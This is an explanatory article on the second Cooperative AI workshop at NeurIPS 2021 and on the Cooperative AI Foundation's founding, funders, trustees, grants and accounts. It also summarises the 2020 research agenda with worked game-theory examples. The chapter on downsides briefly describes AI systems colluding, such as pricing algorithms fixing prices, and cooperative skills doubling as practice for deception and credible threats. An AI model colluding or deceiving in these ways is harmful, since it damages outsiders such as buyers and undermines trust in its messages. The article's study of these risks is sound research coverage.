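# The Second Cooperative AI Workshop (NeurIPS 2021) and the Launch of the Cooperative AI Foundation

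## What Cooperative AI meant in December 2020

The second Cooperative AI workshop took place online on 14 December 2021 as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest annual machine learning conferences. Researchers from computer science and the social sciences discussed how AI systems could learn to cooperate with one another and with people.

Most NeurIPS workshops last one day, and the guidance that NeurIPS (2021) gave to organisers describes them as an informal venue for work in progress. Papers for this one could run to eight pages. The accepted papers went online as what the event's web page, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Workshops* (2021), calls "non-archival reports", which means they do not count as formal publications and can still be submitted to a journal or another conference. The programme is therefore better evidence of what people were working on in 2021 than of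 what they had established.

The workshop's vocabulary came from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020). Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Oxford, wrote this research agenda with seven co-authors from the AI laboratory DeepMind. The first draft dates from August 2019, and the version of 15 December 2020 was for the first Cooperative AI workshop, at that year's NeurIPS. GovAI, Dafoe's research centre, credits the paper in an online abstract with the creation of a $15 million foundation.

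### Three kinds of game

Much of the agenda is based on a distinction from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In the tables below, one player picks a row and the other picks a column, and neither sees the other's choice first. Each cell lists the row player's payoff, meaning how good the outcome is for that player, followed by the column player's.

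In a game of pure common interest, whatever makes one player better off makes the other better off too. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a road that has no rules yet:

| | Keep left | Keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Keep right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Row expects Column to keep left, keeping left earns 1 and keeping right earns 0, so Row keeps left. For the same reason, Row keeps right if he expects Column to keep right. Neither driver wants to cheat, but the payoffs don't favour either side, so two strangers who each toss a coin will fail to coordinate half the time. Once a convention exists, drivers follow it without enforcement.

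Mixed-motive games are those in which interests partly agree and partly conflict; the 2021 workshop's term "general-sum" covers them. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, here with the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row loses 0.5 by cooperating and gets 0 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and so does Column, who faces the same payoffs. Both therefore defect and get 0, when they could have had 1 each. The exact figures don't matter, because according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the dilemma requires only that each player does best by defecting alone, second best under mutual cooperation, third best under mutual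 defection, and worst by cooperating alone. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own move.

The third kind is the zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two players each show one side of a coin; Row wins if the sides match and Column wins if they differ:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
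| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Either player can exploit a predictable opponent. If Row favours heads, Column can show tails and win more often than not. Both players are therefore safest choosing at random with equal odds, which earns each of them 0 on average. They have nothing to negotiate about, because any outcome that is better for Row is worse for Column.

### The case against so much chess

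AI research had won much of its fame in zero-sum games such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Researchers had good technical reasons to study these games. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy with the best worst-case result is also an equilibrium strategy. It guarantees a minimum result, and a computer can find it efficiently in games of moderate size. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds two practical reasons. Progress is easy to measure by whether the program beats its opponent, and opponents of rising skill provide a ready-made training curriculum.

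Dafoe and colleagues thought the field had focused too much on pure conflict. They point out that if two players have two moves each, and only the ranking of the outcomes counts, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is therefore rare among possible games, but this doesn't establish how rare it is in real life, where they state a belief without a count to support it.

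Their other evidence is an analysis of citations. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about several interacting agents into common interest, mixed motives and conflicting interest, and then looked at which kinds other papers cited. In papers on machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to conflicting-interest work, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

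That difference between fields is real, but it is only modest support for saying that machine learning "focused heavily" on conflict. Even in machine learning, at least about 85% of the multi-agent citations went to papers that the keywords did not mark as pure conflict. The keyword sorting is also a rough proxy, by the paper's own description. And work on zero-sum games can help elsewhere. Counterfactual regret minimisation, a method from research on poker programs, later improved results in mixed-motive settings, as the paper acknowledges.

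By 2020 researchers were already moving away from pure conflict, mostly towards common-interest games such as Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, and Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen together. Dafoe and colleagues welcomed this but asked for research on mixed motives to complement it, because trust, deception and broken promises arise only where interests diverge. Mastering the driving game above, for example, does not teach two programs what to do in a prisoner's dilemma.

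### What the field was supposed to be

The paper defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It recommends a technically precise scope to keep the term distinct from "aligned", "trustworthy" or "beneficial" AI.

The definition may not be precise enough to prevent this. It covers people cooperating with people through software, machines cooperating with machines, and every mixture. "Joint welfare" is clear enough when a change benefits everybody, but much less clear when several bargains are available and each favours someone different. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* already narrows the scope to building artificial learners that reach high joint welfare in social dilemmas, across a wide range of settings.

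A second distinction, between "vertical" and "horizontal" coordination, does more to define the field's boundaries. Vertical coordination is between a machine and its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. The principal's wishes have priority, and the task is to align the machine with them. If that succeeds, the two have a pure common interest. Horizontal coordination involves several principals whose preferences all count, and Dafoe and colleagues consider it central to Cooperative AI. They take each agent's basic preferences as given and ask how the agents can get along. On this view, building a robot that learns what its one user wants is useful work near the edge of the field.

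*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives an example of how the horizontal problem could remain once every machine is aligned. Two AI agents each supply half of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half. People care only about the quality of the whole service, which equals the lower of the two. The agents care about that too, but the one that chooses the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4. If they tie, each gets a bonus of 2.

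If both choose 7, each scores 9. An agent that drops to 6 scores 6 + 4 = 10. The other's best response is then 5, which earns 9, while matching at 6 would earn 8. The undercutting continues until both offer 0 and score 2 each. It stops there because an agent that raises its quality alone gets nothing. A bonus of 4 looks like a lot of misalignment on a seven-point scale, but Conitzer and Oesterheld note that a longer scale can bring the agents' goals as close to the human one as you like, and the collapse still happens.

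### Four capabilities

The bulk of the agenda concerns four things that agents need in order to cooperate, and self-driving cars supply an example of each.

The first is **understanding**, which means predicting what others will do, if necessary by working out what they believe and want. For example, a self-driving car needs to judge whether a pedestrian walking fast while looking at a phone has noticed it, and whether the driver in the next lane is trying to cross several lanes in a hurry.

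**Communication** includes a police officer waving a car through a junction, or an urgent warning to the cars behind about debris. The difficulty for parties with a common interest is finding a shared language, and mixed motives add the problem of lying. The paper illustrates this with Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If both swerve, they get 1 each; if only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5; if neither swerves, both get 0. Each driver would like to announce "I'm going straight" and has reason to pretend not to have heard the other. Chicken also shows a weakness in the definition, because three of its four outcomes give the same joint welfare of 2, and the drivers disagree about which is best.

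**Commitment** addresses cases where agents fully understand the situation but can't trust each other. Car B would let car A into its lane if A could commit to moving on across it rather than staying there. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an unconditional promise by Row to cooperate doesn't help even if Row keeps it, because Column can get 1.5 by defecting. But if Row can commit to cooperating if and only if Column does, Column gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, so it does better to cooperate. The hard part is making such commitments binding, and the paper's candidate methods include contracts, reputation and tamper-resistant hardware.

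Finally there are **institutions**, which in the paper range from unspoken norms to legal systems. For cars, they include congestion charges, or a navigation app that spreads traffic so that everybody arrives sooner and nobody gains by ignoring it. Institutions often work by changing the game, for example by repeating it. Suppose the same two players meet in the prisoner's dilemma round after round, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Let each round's payoff count for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Cooperating for ever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), while defecting now earns 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Players who care enough about future rounds, with γ at least 1/3, therefore do at least as well by cooperating.

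All four are skills, or structures that stand in for skills, and none is a matter of being nice. Dafoe stressed this years later in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation with a podcast. He said that someone who sends an AI system to bargain for them wants a faithful delegate rather than a generous one, and that the question is whether two such delegates can still find the deal that benefits both sides.

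### The downsides, and the reply to them

A skill that isn't niceness can do harm, and the agenda devotes a chapter to how.

Cooperation can hurt those outside it. Cryptocurrencies and the reputation systems of dark-web markets help criminals cooperate. Bidders can rig an auction, and firms can fix prices. The paper cites work suggesting that pricing algorithms may raise the risk of collusion even without explicit communication. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also devotes a section to collusion between AI systems. It notes that intent to collude may be hard to find in something as simple as a trading algorithm, which is a problem for laws written with human conspirators in mind.

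Cooperative skills also have harmful by-products. An agent that understands its partner's goals also understands the partner's weaknesses. Learning to recognise honest messages, and to send messages that others believe, is practice for deceiving them. A device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible.

The last problem is that cooperation often depends on coercion. Contracts work because breaking them brings a penalty. Competition between groups may also be one of the best ways to teach agents to cooperate within a group, in which case it will be hard to train them to cooperate without also training them to compete.

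Dafoe and colleagues answer with the hypothesis that large and widely distributed increases in cooperative skill tend, on balance, to improve welfare. They call it the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial" and offer it as a baseline, leaving much of it open. They give two theoretical arguments and one historical argument for it.

The first theoretical argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a second-order effect. If the skill is "widely distributed", the argument goes, the direct gains should usually be larger than the harm. But "second-order" describes where the harm comes in the chain of causes, not its size. When sellers fix prices, buyers typically lose more than the sellers gain, because some worthwhile purchases no longer happen. The argument depends almost entirely on the skill being widely distributed,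 and it doesn't show that this would happen.

The second is that gains in coercive skill cancel out. If two chess players both train, neither gains much of an edge, but if two people get better at cooperating, both benefit. This requires the two sides to improve at about the same rate. The argument also fits theft better than destruction, as the paper concedes, because damage done to both sides doesn't cancel out. The paper's answer is deterrence, since leaders with nuclear weapons have moderated their aggression against each other. That may be right, but the evidence is a single stretch of history of under eighty years, and one failure would do enormous harm.

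The historical argument is the weakest of the three. Single cells gave way to organisms, and tribes to cities and states, so larger cooperative structures seem to have outcompeted smaller, more quarrelsome ones. But a structure can outcompete its rivals without making its members better off. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe himself said that the health and welfare of the median human probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the Industrial Revolution, when many of those cities and states arose. The paper also attributes the same transitions to competition between groups when explaining why cooperation and coercion are hard to separate, so the transitions are poor evidence that cooperative skill will do good on its own.

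The chapter ends with a more practical suggestion, which is to look for skills that help cooperation more than coercion. Cheap talk, meaning nonbinding messages that an agent can send without any loss to itself, might qualify, because an agent that keeps getting misled can stop listening. Contracts that need every party's consent might also qualify, because few people would agree to be threatened.

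## How the foundation was set up and what became of the $15 million pledge

The Cooperative AI Foundation, one of the workshop's sponsors, was set up in stages. Allan Dafoe and five co-authors announced it on 4 May 2021 in a commentary in the journal *Nature*. The foundation described itself as "forthcoming" and its board as "prospective" on an early version of its website. The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss nonprofit, had committed $15 million to the foundation.

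The company was incorporated on 30 June 2021, according to Companies House, the UK's register of companies. It amended its articles in November 2022 (Charity Commission, *Governing document Cooperative AI Foundation*) and registered as a charity on 12 December 2022 (Charity Commission, *Governance Cooperative AI Foundation*). Its legal purposes are to advance education and research, with a focus on "cooperative intelligence", and to protect the public by promoting safe AI. Cooperative intelligence here means methods of achieving or improving cooperation with AI systems or with humans.

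When the workshop opened on 14 December 2021, the foundation had been public for seven months and a company for five and a half. It became a registered charity almost exactly a year later. Its announcements and filings contain no sign of a launch event at the workshop, so it is imprecise at best to say that the foundation launched in December 2021.

### The argument in *Nature*

Dafoe wrote the commentary, *Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground*, with Yoram Bachrach, Gillian Hadfield, Eric Horvitz, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel. Larson's department, the Cheriton School of Computer Science at the University of Waterloo, summarised it in *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). AI assistants and recommendation algorithms deal with billions of people every day and understand very little about them. On roads, in financial markets and in computer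 security, AI systems will also increasingly deal with each other at high speed. Dafoe and his co-authors warned that systems that do this badly could fail at their own jobs and damage relationships between people.

Their remedy was a science of Cooperative AI, with help from psychologists, lawyers, historians, economists and others who already study cooperation. They thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. If general progress in AI produced cooperative skill anyway, a new foundation would have little reason to spend $15 million on it.

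Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter in a personal capacity, sorted the commentary's proposals by who cooperates with whom. Two AI systems might play Hanabi or the negotiation game Diplomacy together. An AI system might work out what a person wants and help them get it. Software might also help people cooperate with each other, as machine translation does.

Shah agreed that success at any of these would probably make the world better, and asked how each would affect existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Systems that can cooperate with any kind of agent should be better at avoiding conflict, failed bargains and commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself first. Systems that understand humans in particular should be easier to align with the person they serve. This is the vertical problem, which the 2020 agenda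 had put near the edge of the field. Shah was most hopeful about systems that help others cooperate, because these could also reduce the risks from biological threats, nuclear war and climate change. He saw the other two as almost special cases of this, in which the AI is itself one of the parties.

Shah had doubts about the commentary's method for getting AI systems to cooperate. It promoted multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which each program's reward depends on what the others do. Shah found this plausible but not obvious. He could imagine that it would be better to train a large language model on text first and then use human judgments to make it cooperative.

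That was a good guess about where the field would go, since by 2024 the foundation was running a contest for language models. Language models also give some reason to doubt the by-product claim, because they learn from a great deal of human writing about manners and bargaining before anyone trains them to cooperate. The claim could still hold for harder cases, such as dealing with an agent that has reasons to lie, but neither summary of the commentary reports evidence for it.

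### The trustees and the funder

The five founding trustees were Dafoe, Hadfield, Horvitz, Dario Amodei and Ruairi Donnelly. Dafoe chaired the board, and Donnelly was its link to the funder. Horvitz is Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Hadfield is a professor of government and policy, and Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic.

In a statement for the Cooperative AI Foundation's website, CERR said it aimed to enable research into how to improve life for future generations. It was founded in 2019 and renamed Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to *Polaris Ventures*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It has since become Macroscopic Ventures. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists its current concerns as existential risks from conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems, and puts its 2025 grants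 at around $30 million.

According to successive edits to the EA Forum wiki, the funder, CERR, had equity of about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in assets that were hard to sell. By July 2022 the figure was about $200 million. Wiki edits are weak evidence for exact sums, but if they are roughly right, the $15 million pledge was a third of CERR's equity at the end of 2020 and only about 4% of its equity at the end of May 2021, the month it made the pledge.

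Some of CERR's money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. Donnelly was FTX's chief of staff and had co-founded CERR, a Swiss charity, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, which summarises a report by WSJ Pro Bankruptcy. In 2019 FTX offered early employees its new digital token at 5 cents. Donnelly's lawyer said that Donnelly asked to exchange $562,000 of salary for about 11.2 million tokens, and that FTX sent them to CERR as a grant at his request. Public trading opened at $1 a few weeks later, and CERR made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020. The summary does not connect those sales to the $15 million.

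CERR also invested in Amodei's company, Anthropic. It joined the first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021, and the next round, led by FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried.

One of the five trustees had therefore co-founded the foundation's main funder, which had also invested in a company that another trustee ran. That is a lot of overlap for a board that decides on the larger grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* gives the threshold for a board decision as £200,000; a year later it was £50,000. Such overlap is common when one donor sets up a charity, and nothing in the accounts suggests that anyone abused it. The trustees took no pay, and they reported no transactions with related parties for 2023 or 2024.

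All the original board members stayed until 2025. Amodei resigned on 1 March, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*, which gives no reason. Hadfield succeeded Dafoe as chair on 15 May, and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, joined the same day. Donnelly left on 6 June. Jesse Clifton, who makes grants at Macroscopic Ventures, joined that day, so the funder kept its connection to the board.

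Graepel followed in October, so four of the *Nature* commentary's six authors have served as trustees. Horvitz may have left since. A copy of the charity register, OpenCharities' *Cooperative Ai Foundation*, omits him, although the foundation's own website lists him as a trustee alongside the newer members.

### The first grants

The foundation chose its first two grant recipients before it was ready to take applications. It named them in its undated *Announcements*. Its later grants list shows both grants starting in 2021, and the university that received the larger one reported it in February 2022.

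That grant was $500,000 for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, led by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. CERR gave the lab another $3 million directly, a commitment that the EA Forum dates to September 2021. The lab aimed to develop a game theory suited to advanced, autonomous AI agents. In the university's article *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall*, Conitzer said that independent AI systems did not yet interact in many situations, but that the concern was how often they would in future. He later co-wrote *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, the source of the earlier example about service quality.

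The Oxford grant was for $200,000, or £166,370 in the later list, and ran until 2023. It paid for Christian Schroeder de Witt to join Jakob Foerster's new lab as its first postdoctoral researcher. The lab studies agents that consider how other agents learn and may try to influence that learning. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent that knows its partner learns from experience can reward cooperation and punish defection until the partner finds that it does better by cooperating.

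Neither grant can be identified in the accounts for late 2022, which show only £12,750 in grants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2023 accounts include £308,855 for Carnegie Mellon. The grants list has only one award to that university, so this is probably a large part of the $500,000, recorded about two years after the grant began.

### What the accounts show

The Charity Commission's *Financial history Cooperative AI Foundation* lists the foundation's income as £2.42 million for the six months ending in December 2022. The period was short because the foundation had moved the end of its financial year from June to December. The foundation began the period with £126,704 in funds.

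| Period | Income | Spending | Grants within spending | Funds at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2022 | £2,423,943 | £91,509 | £12,750 | £2,459,138 |
| 2023 | £1,970,726 | £2,345,257 | £1,811,577 | £2,084,607 |
| 2024 | £2,368,177 | £1,731,887 | £1,028,238 | £2,720,897 |

The jump in late 2022 is partly due to accounting, because the foundation counts a grant as income once it is entitled to the money, even if the money has not arrived. At the end of 2022 it had £201,436 in the bank and £2.26 million under "prepayments and accrued income", so most of that half-year's income had probably not been received yet. A year later it had £3.6 million in the bank.

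The trustees attribute almost all the income in the following two years to the same funder. In the 2023 accounts, they report £1,948,409 as that year's share of a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris Ventures. In the 2024 accounts, they report $3.0 million as that year's share of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures.

These appear to be the same promise stated in two currencies. The grants list includes $500,000 for Stanford University, which the 2023 accounts record as £392,695, implying a rate of about $1.27 to the pound. At that rate, $11.4 million is £8.95 million.

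How the four-year commitment relates to the $15 million is much less clear. Neither set of accounts mentions the original pledge or specifies which four years the commitment covers. The commitment could be part of the pledge, with the other $3.6 million paid earlier or due later, or it could be a new agreement that replaced the pledge. The foundation and the university both describe CERR's $3 million for Carnegie Mellon as separate money, although the amount is close to that $3.6 million.

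The evidence doesn't establish that the $3.6 million is a shortfall. In its 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, the Cooperative AI Foundation still described itself as backed by a $15 million commitment. It also sought a leader who could build "a diversified funding base", which makes sense for a charity that has depended so heavily on one donor.

Lack of money doesn't seem to have limited the foundation. From July 2022 to the end of 2024 it recorded income of £6.76 million and spent £4.17 million. Its policy was to keep at least three months of operating costs, about £150,000, in reserve, and the trustees described its reserves as "way in excess" of that. For 2024 they had planned to commit up to £1.57 million in new research funding, if they found enough good proposals. They received just over 350 applications under a new grant process and funded three, for £657,000. Even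 with PhD fellowships and other awards, the year's grants came to £1.03 million.

Fewer than one in a hundred applicants succeeded, either because the bar was very high or because many had misunderstood what the foundation wanted. The trustees seem to have suspected that misunderstanding was at least partly to blame, since they wrote more specific guidelines for 2025 and asked only the best applicants for a full proposal.

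The Cooperative AI Foundation has demanding criteria for grants. According to its website, it considers whether work is important, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it is likely to make progress. It also favours skills that raise welfare in many settings over skills that are equally useful for deception or threats. This preference was a practical suggestion at the end of the 2020 agenda's chapter on harms, and the foundation uses it as a test for grants.

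### After the first year

The foundation's best-attended projects were its contests. For NeurIPS 2023, it worked with Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a contest using Melting Pot, an existing set of tests for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Entrants built agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in new situations where interests partly conflicted. To do this, the agents had to bargain and enforce commitments. The foundation counted 672 submissions from 117 teams, which competed for $10,000 in prizes.

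The NeurIPS 2024 contest replaced those agents with language models. It used Concordia, software in which language models create open-ended worlds in text, much like a tabletop role-playing game. The Cooperative AI Foundation received 878 submissions from 197 participants. Only 15 submissions did better than the strongest baseline agent, but the organisers' main goal was to build a community of researchers interested in cooperation among language models.

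About 50 early-career researchers attended the first summer school in 2023, and 46 attended the next in 2024. In autumn 2024, 150 people applied for the first PhD fellowships. The foundation accepted 16, eight with full funding and eight as "affiliates" with other benefits. After the 2024 summer school, 74% of attendees said it had made them keener on a career in the field. The trustees acknowledged that figures like this measure how well an event went, and that most of the effects they hope for will take years to appear.

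The foundation also began to work on policy. In 2024 it contributed to the European Union's code of practice under the AI Act, and the trustees reported that later drafts included most of its additions on risks from several interacting AI systems. It published its main report on these risks, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, on 19 February 2025, according to its *Blog*. From November 2023 a managing director and a research director jointly led the staff. Fernández Ashman (2026) announced in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that Brigit Goebelbecker, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, would become the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026.

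The Cooperative AI Foundation began its largest funding effort so far on 11 June 2026, with *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). Schmidt Sciences is a research philanthropy, and ARIA is a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supports the call. The fund of up to $10 million is more than twice the total of all grants in the foundation's accounts from July 2022 to the end of 2024. The partners did not publish how much each would contribute, so the sum is a poor measure of the foundation's own resources.

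Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or, in a higher tier, up to $1 million. The funding was for research on what happens when large numbers of AI agents belonging to different people and companies interact, the horizontal problem from the 2020 agenda. The call covered realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents fail, and ways to monitor agents already in use. It also covered attempts to break the systems that agents will rely on to prove their identity, build a reputation and make binding commitments. Applications closed on 9 August 2026, with awards due that autumn.

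## The workshop of 14 December 2021 and how its agenda differed from 2020

None of the nine people who organised the first Cooperative AI workshop, on 12 December 2020, organised the second. Four of them became founding trustees of the new foundation, six wrote the *Nature* commentary that announced it, and one, Vincent Conitzer, led the lab that received the larger of its first two grants.

Five machine learning researchers took over running the workshop. The call for papers, the Cooperative AI Workshop's *NeurIPS 2021 Workshop* (2021), gives their affiliations at the time: Edward Hughes of DeepMind, Natasha Jaques of Google Brain and UC Berkeley, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, and Kalesha Bullard and Noam Brown of Facebook AI Research. The foundation's website now lists later affiliations, such as OpenAI for Brown. Hughes, Jaques and Bullard had already reviewed papers for the first workshop,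 and Jaques had moderated most of its question sessions. Foerster ran the Oxford lab that received the other early grant.

The sponsors also changed, except for DeepMind, which supported both workshops. In 2020 the others were the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British machine learning charity, and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together. In 2021 they were the Cooperative AI Foundation and the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute. Gillian Hadfield directed the institute and was a trustee of the foundation.

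### A day online

NeurIPS (2021) was entirely online and kept its last two days for workshops. The Cooperative AI workshop ran from 8:20 a.m. Eastern time to closing remarks at 5 p.m. The Cooperative AI Workshop (2021) timetable marks only one of the six invited talks as live. Each speaker then had 15 minutes for live questions. Authors had two hours to show their posters, up from one in 2020. They used GatherTown, a website where visitors walk an avatar around a virtual room and talk to whoever is nearby.

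On its site, the Cooperative AI Workshop (2021) set a submission deadline of 25 September and promised decisions by 26 October. Review was double-blind. The organisers barred papers already accepted at the main NeurIPS conference or another machine learning or AI conference. The 2020 call had no such rule, so the 2021 papers should be a somewhat better sample of new work.

The 2021 workshop also added a mentoring scheme that paired researchers in the first three years of a PhD with senior researchers, who gave an hour or two of feedback on a paper meant for the workshop. If mentors ran short, people from underrepresented groups had priority. In the call, the organisers said they had more mentees than mentors and asked for volunteers.

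### Wanting to cooperate, and managing to

The organisers planned the workshop along two "axes". One was how to give AI systems an incentive to cooperate, which is the problem in mixed-motive games such as the prisoner's dilemma. The organisers wanted algorithms that do well in these games and also encourage others to cooperate. They mentioned avoiding disasters in traffic and reaching agreement in bargaining, and hoped that such systems would eventually help people design better incentives for themselves.

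The other axis was coordination among agents that already have an incentive to cooperate. These agents still need shared conventions, a common language and some division of labour.

A standard example shows why this is hard. Two players with identical interests each pull one of ten levers without talking. If they pull the same lever, both get paid; if not, neither gets anything. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

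Two programs trained together on this game by trial and error will probably settle on one of the nine better levers, say the third, and earn 1 every time. A second pair, trained separately, might settle on the seventh. Both pairs have perfect scores, but a program from the first pair earns nothing with a program from the second. If each pair's choice among the nine is random, two programs from different pairs will match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. They would have earned 0.9 every time by pulling the tenth lever, the only one with a different reward.

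Zero-shot coordination tests for this failure. Researchers pair an agent with a partner it did not train with, and the two have no chance to agree on conventions first. Training partners could score highly through either skill or private habits, but habits alone are much less likely to produce a high score with a new partner.

One answer is a training method called Other-Play. According to a talk abstract from RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's AI research institute, it favours behaviour more compatible with humans. In the lever game, it would shuffle the labels of the nine equivalent levers separately for each partner during training. Pulling "the third lever" is then rewarded only one time in nine, while the tenth lever still earns 0.9 every time, so the program learns to pull the tenth.

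This depends on knowing which options are equivalent, which is easy with levers but much harder in a kitchen or on a road. Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues argue in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* that methods of this kind need strong assumptions about the environment and can complicate training. Foerster, a co-author, was one of the workshop's organisers and would have known that the problem was still open.

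Coordinating with human partners is harder still. Slides for *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, show two AI agents playing together at the level of human experts. When a person replaces one of them, the remaining agent gets confused. This is a single demonstration, but the lever game predicts the same result.

The organisers called zero-shot coordination a "stepping stone" towards full Cooperative AI, which seems about right. Players in the lever game never have a reason to lie, and the 2020 agenda had asked for more work on situations where they would. The organisers kept that work on the agenda by making incentives a separate axis. Bargaining doesn't fit neatly into the two-part scheme, though. In the game of Chicken, both drivers have an incentive to agree, but they disagree about what to agree on. The organisers put bargaining under incentives,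 but it also involves a good deal of coordination.

### The invited talks

Dorsa Sadigh, a roboticist at Stanford, gave the talk closest to the coordination axis, *The Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Interaction*. She defined conventions as norms that people build through repeated interaction. Linguists have long studied such conventions. For example, two people who keep referring to the same objects use fewer and fewer words, as the Stanford AI Lab explains in an article on this research.

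Sadigh proposed separating what an agent knows about a task from what it knows about a partner. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) explain the idea with basketball in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*. Dribbling and shooting are useful with any teammate, while a hand signal for a pass is specific to one team. A player who changes teams can keep the skills and learn new signals, and a team that takes up a similar game can keep its signals. An AI agent with separate parts for task and partner could likewise keep one and relearn the other, instead of starting from scratch each time.

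This is an easier problem than zero-shot coordination, since the agent has time to learn its new partner's habits. It may also be closer to what a household robot would face. Sadigh ended by asking what conventions emerge in traffic that mixes human drivers and self-driving cars, and how those conventions could help route vehicles.

Bo An, of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, probably spoke on a related topic, but the programme lists only the title of his talk, "Learning to Coordinate in Complex Environments". He works on game theory and reinforcement learning, and led the team that won a Microsoft contest in collaborative AI in 2017.

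Two other talks dealt with incentives. Pablo Castro reported on work with the Bank of Canada in *Estimating Policy Functions in Payment Systems using Reinforcement Learning*. Large banks settle their debts to each other through a national payment system, and each morning a bank decides how much money to put in. That money could be earning interest elsewhere, but if the bank puts in too little, it may have to wait for other banks' payments to arrive before it can make its own. The best amount therefore depends on what the other banks do, and no formula gives it except in simple cases.

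Castro, then at Google Brain, and his co-authors had programs learn the choice by trial and error. In a simplified version with two banks, the programs found the optimal policy. In more complex versions, both learned to reduce their costs, which is a weaker result because the reduced costs can still be far from the minimum. In a later talk, Castro (2022) said the practical aim was to help regulators keep such systems safe and efficient. Each program was learning to cut its own costs, not to cooperate, and the prisoner's dilemma shows how that can leave everybody worse off. A regulator would want to know where this happens, so the work fits the organisers' long-term hope of better incentives for people.

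Nika Haghtalab, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, asked in *Collaborative Machine Learning* why anyone would join a shared project. Haghtalab discussed federated learning, in which many parties train a model together while each keeps its own data. For example, several hospitals might want a program that reads scans. Each needs a certain accuracy on its own patients, and collecting data costs money. A hospital that expects the others to collect plenty can collect little itself, but if they all reason this way, the model will be poor.

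Haghtalab wanted arrangements that benefit participants with different goals and divide the work fairly. In *One for One, or All for All*, Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021) define two conditions for this. An arrangement is stable if no participant can reduce its own contribution and still get the accuracy it needs. It is envy-free if no participant could swap contributions with one who gives less and still get that accuracy. Of the six talks, Haghtalab's seems to fit the incentive axis best, because the parties share a goal but disagree about how much each should contribute.

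Michael Muthukrishna, an economic psychologist at the London School of Economics, took a much longer view in *Cultural Evolution and Human Cooperation*. He began with how odd human cooperation is. People live peacefully among strangers, whereas "a room full of strange chimps is a room full of dead chimps". This is unusual even among humans, since a stranger was a potential threat a few centuries ago and some places are still much less cooperative than others.

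His most useful point for AI researchers was that the mechanisms behind cooperation can undermine one another. A manager who gives a job to an unqualified cousin cooperates with his family but harms his firm. Researchers therefore need to ask with whom an agent cooperates, as well as whether it does. The same mechanisms can also lock in behaviour that is bad for everyone. The abstract mentions lessons for Cooperative AI but doesn't specify them. Hughes was more specific in *New Directions in Cooperative AI*, a seminar for the foundation, where he argued that AI systems could learn from one another as people do, and that this was a neglected route to safe and capable Cooperative AI.

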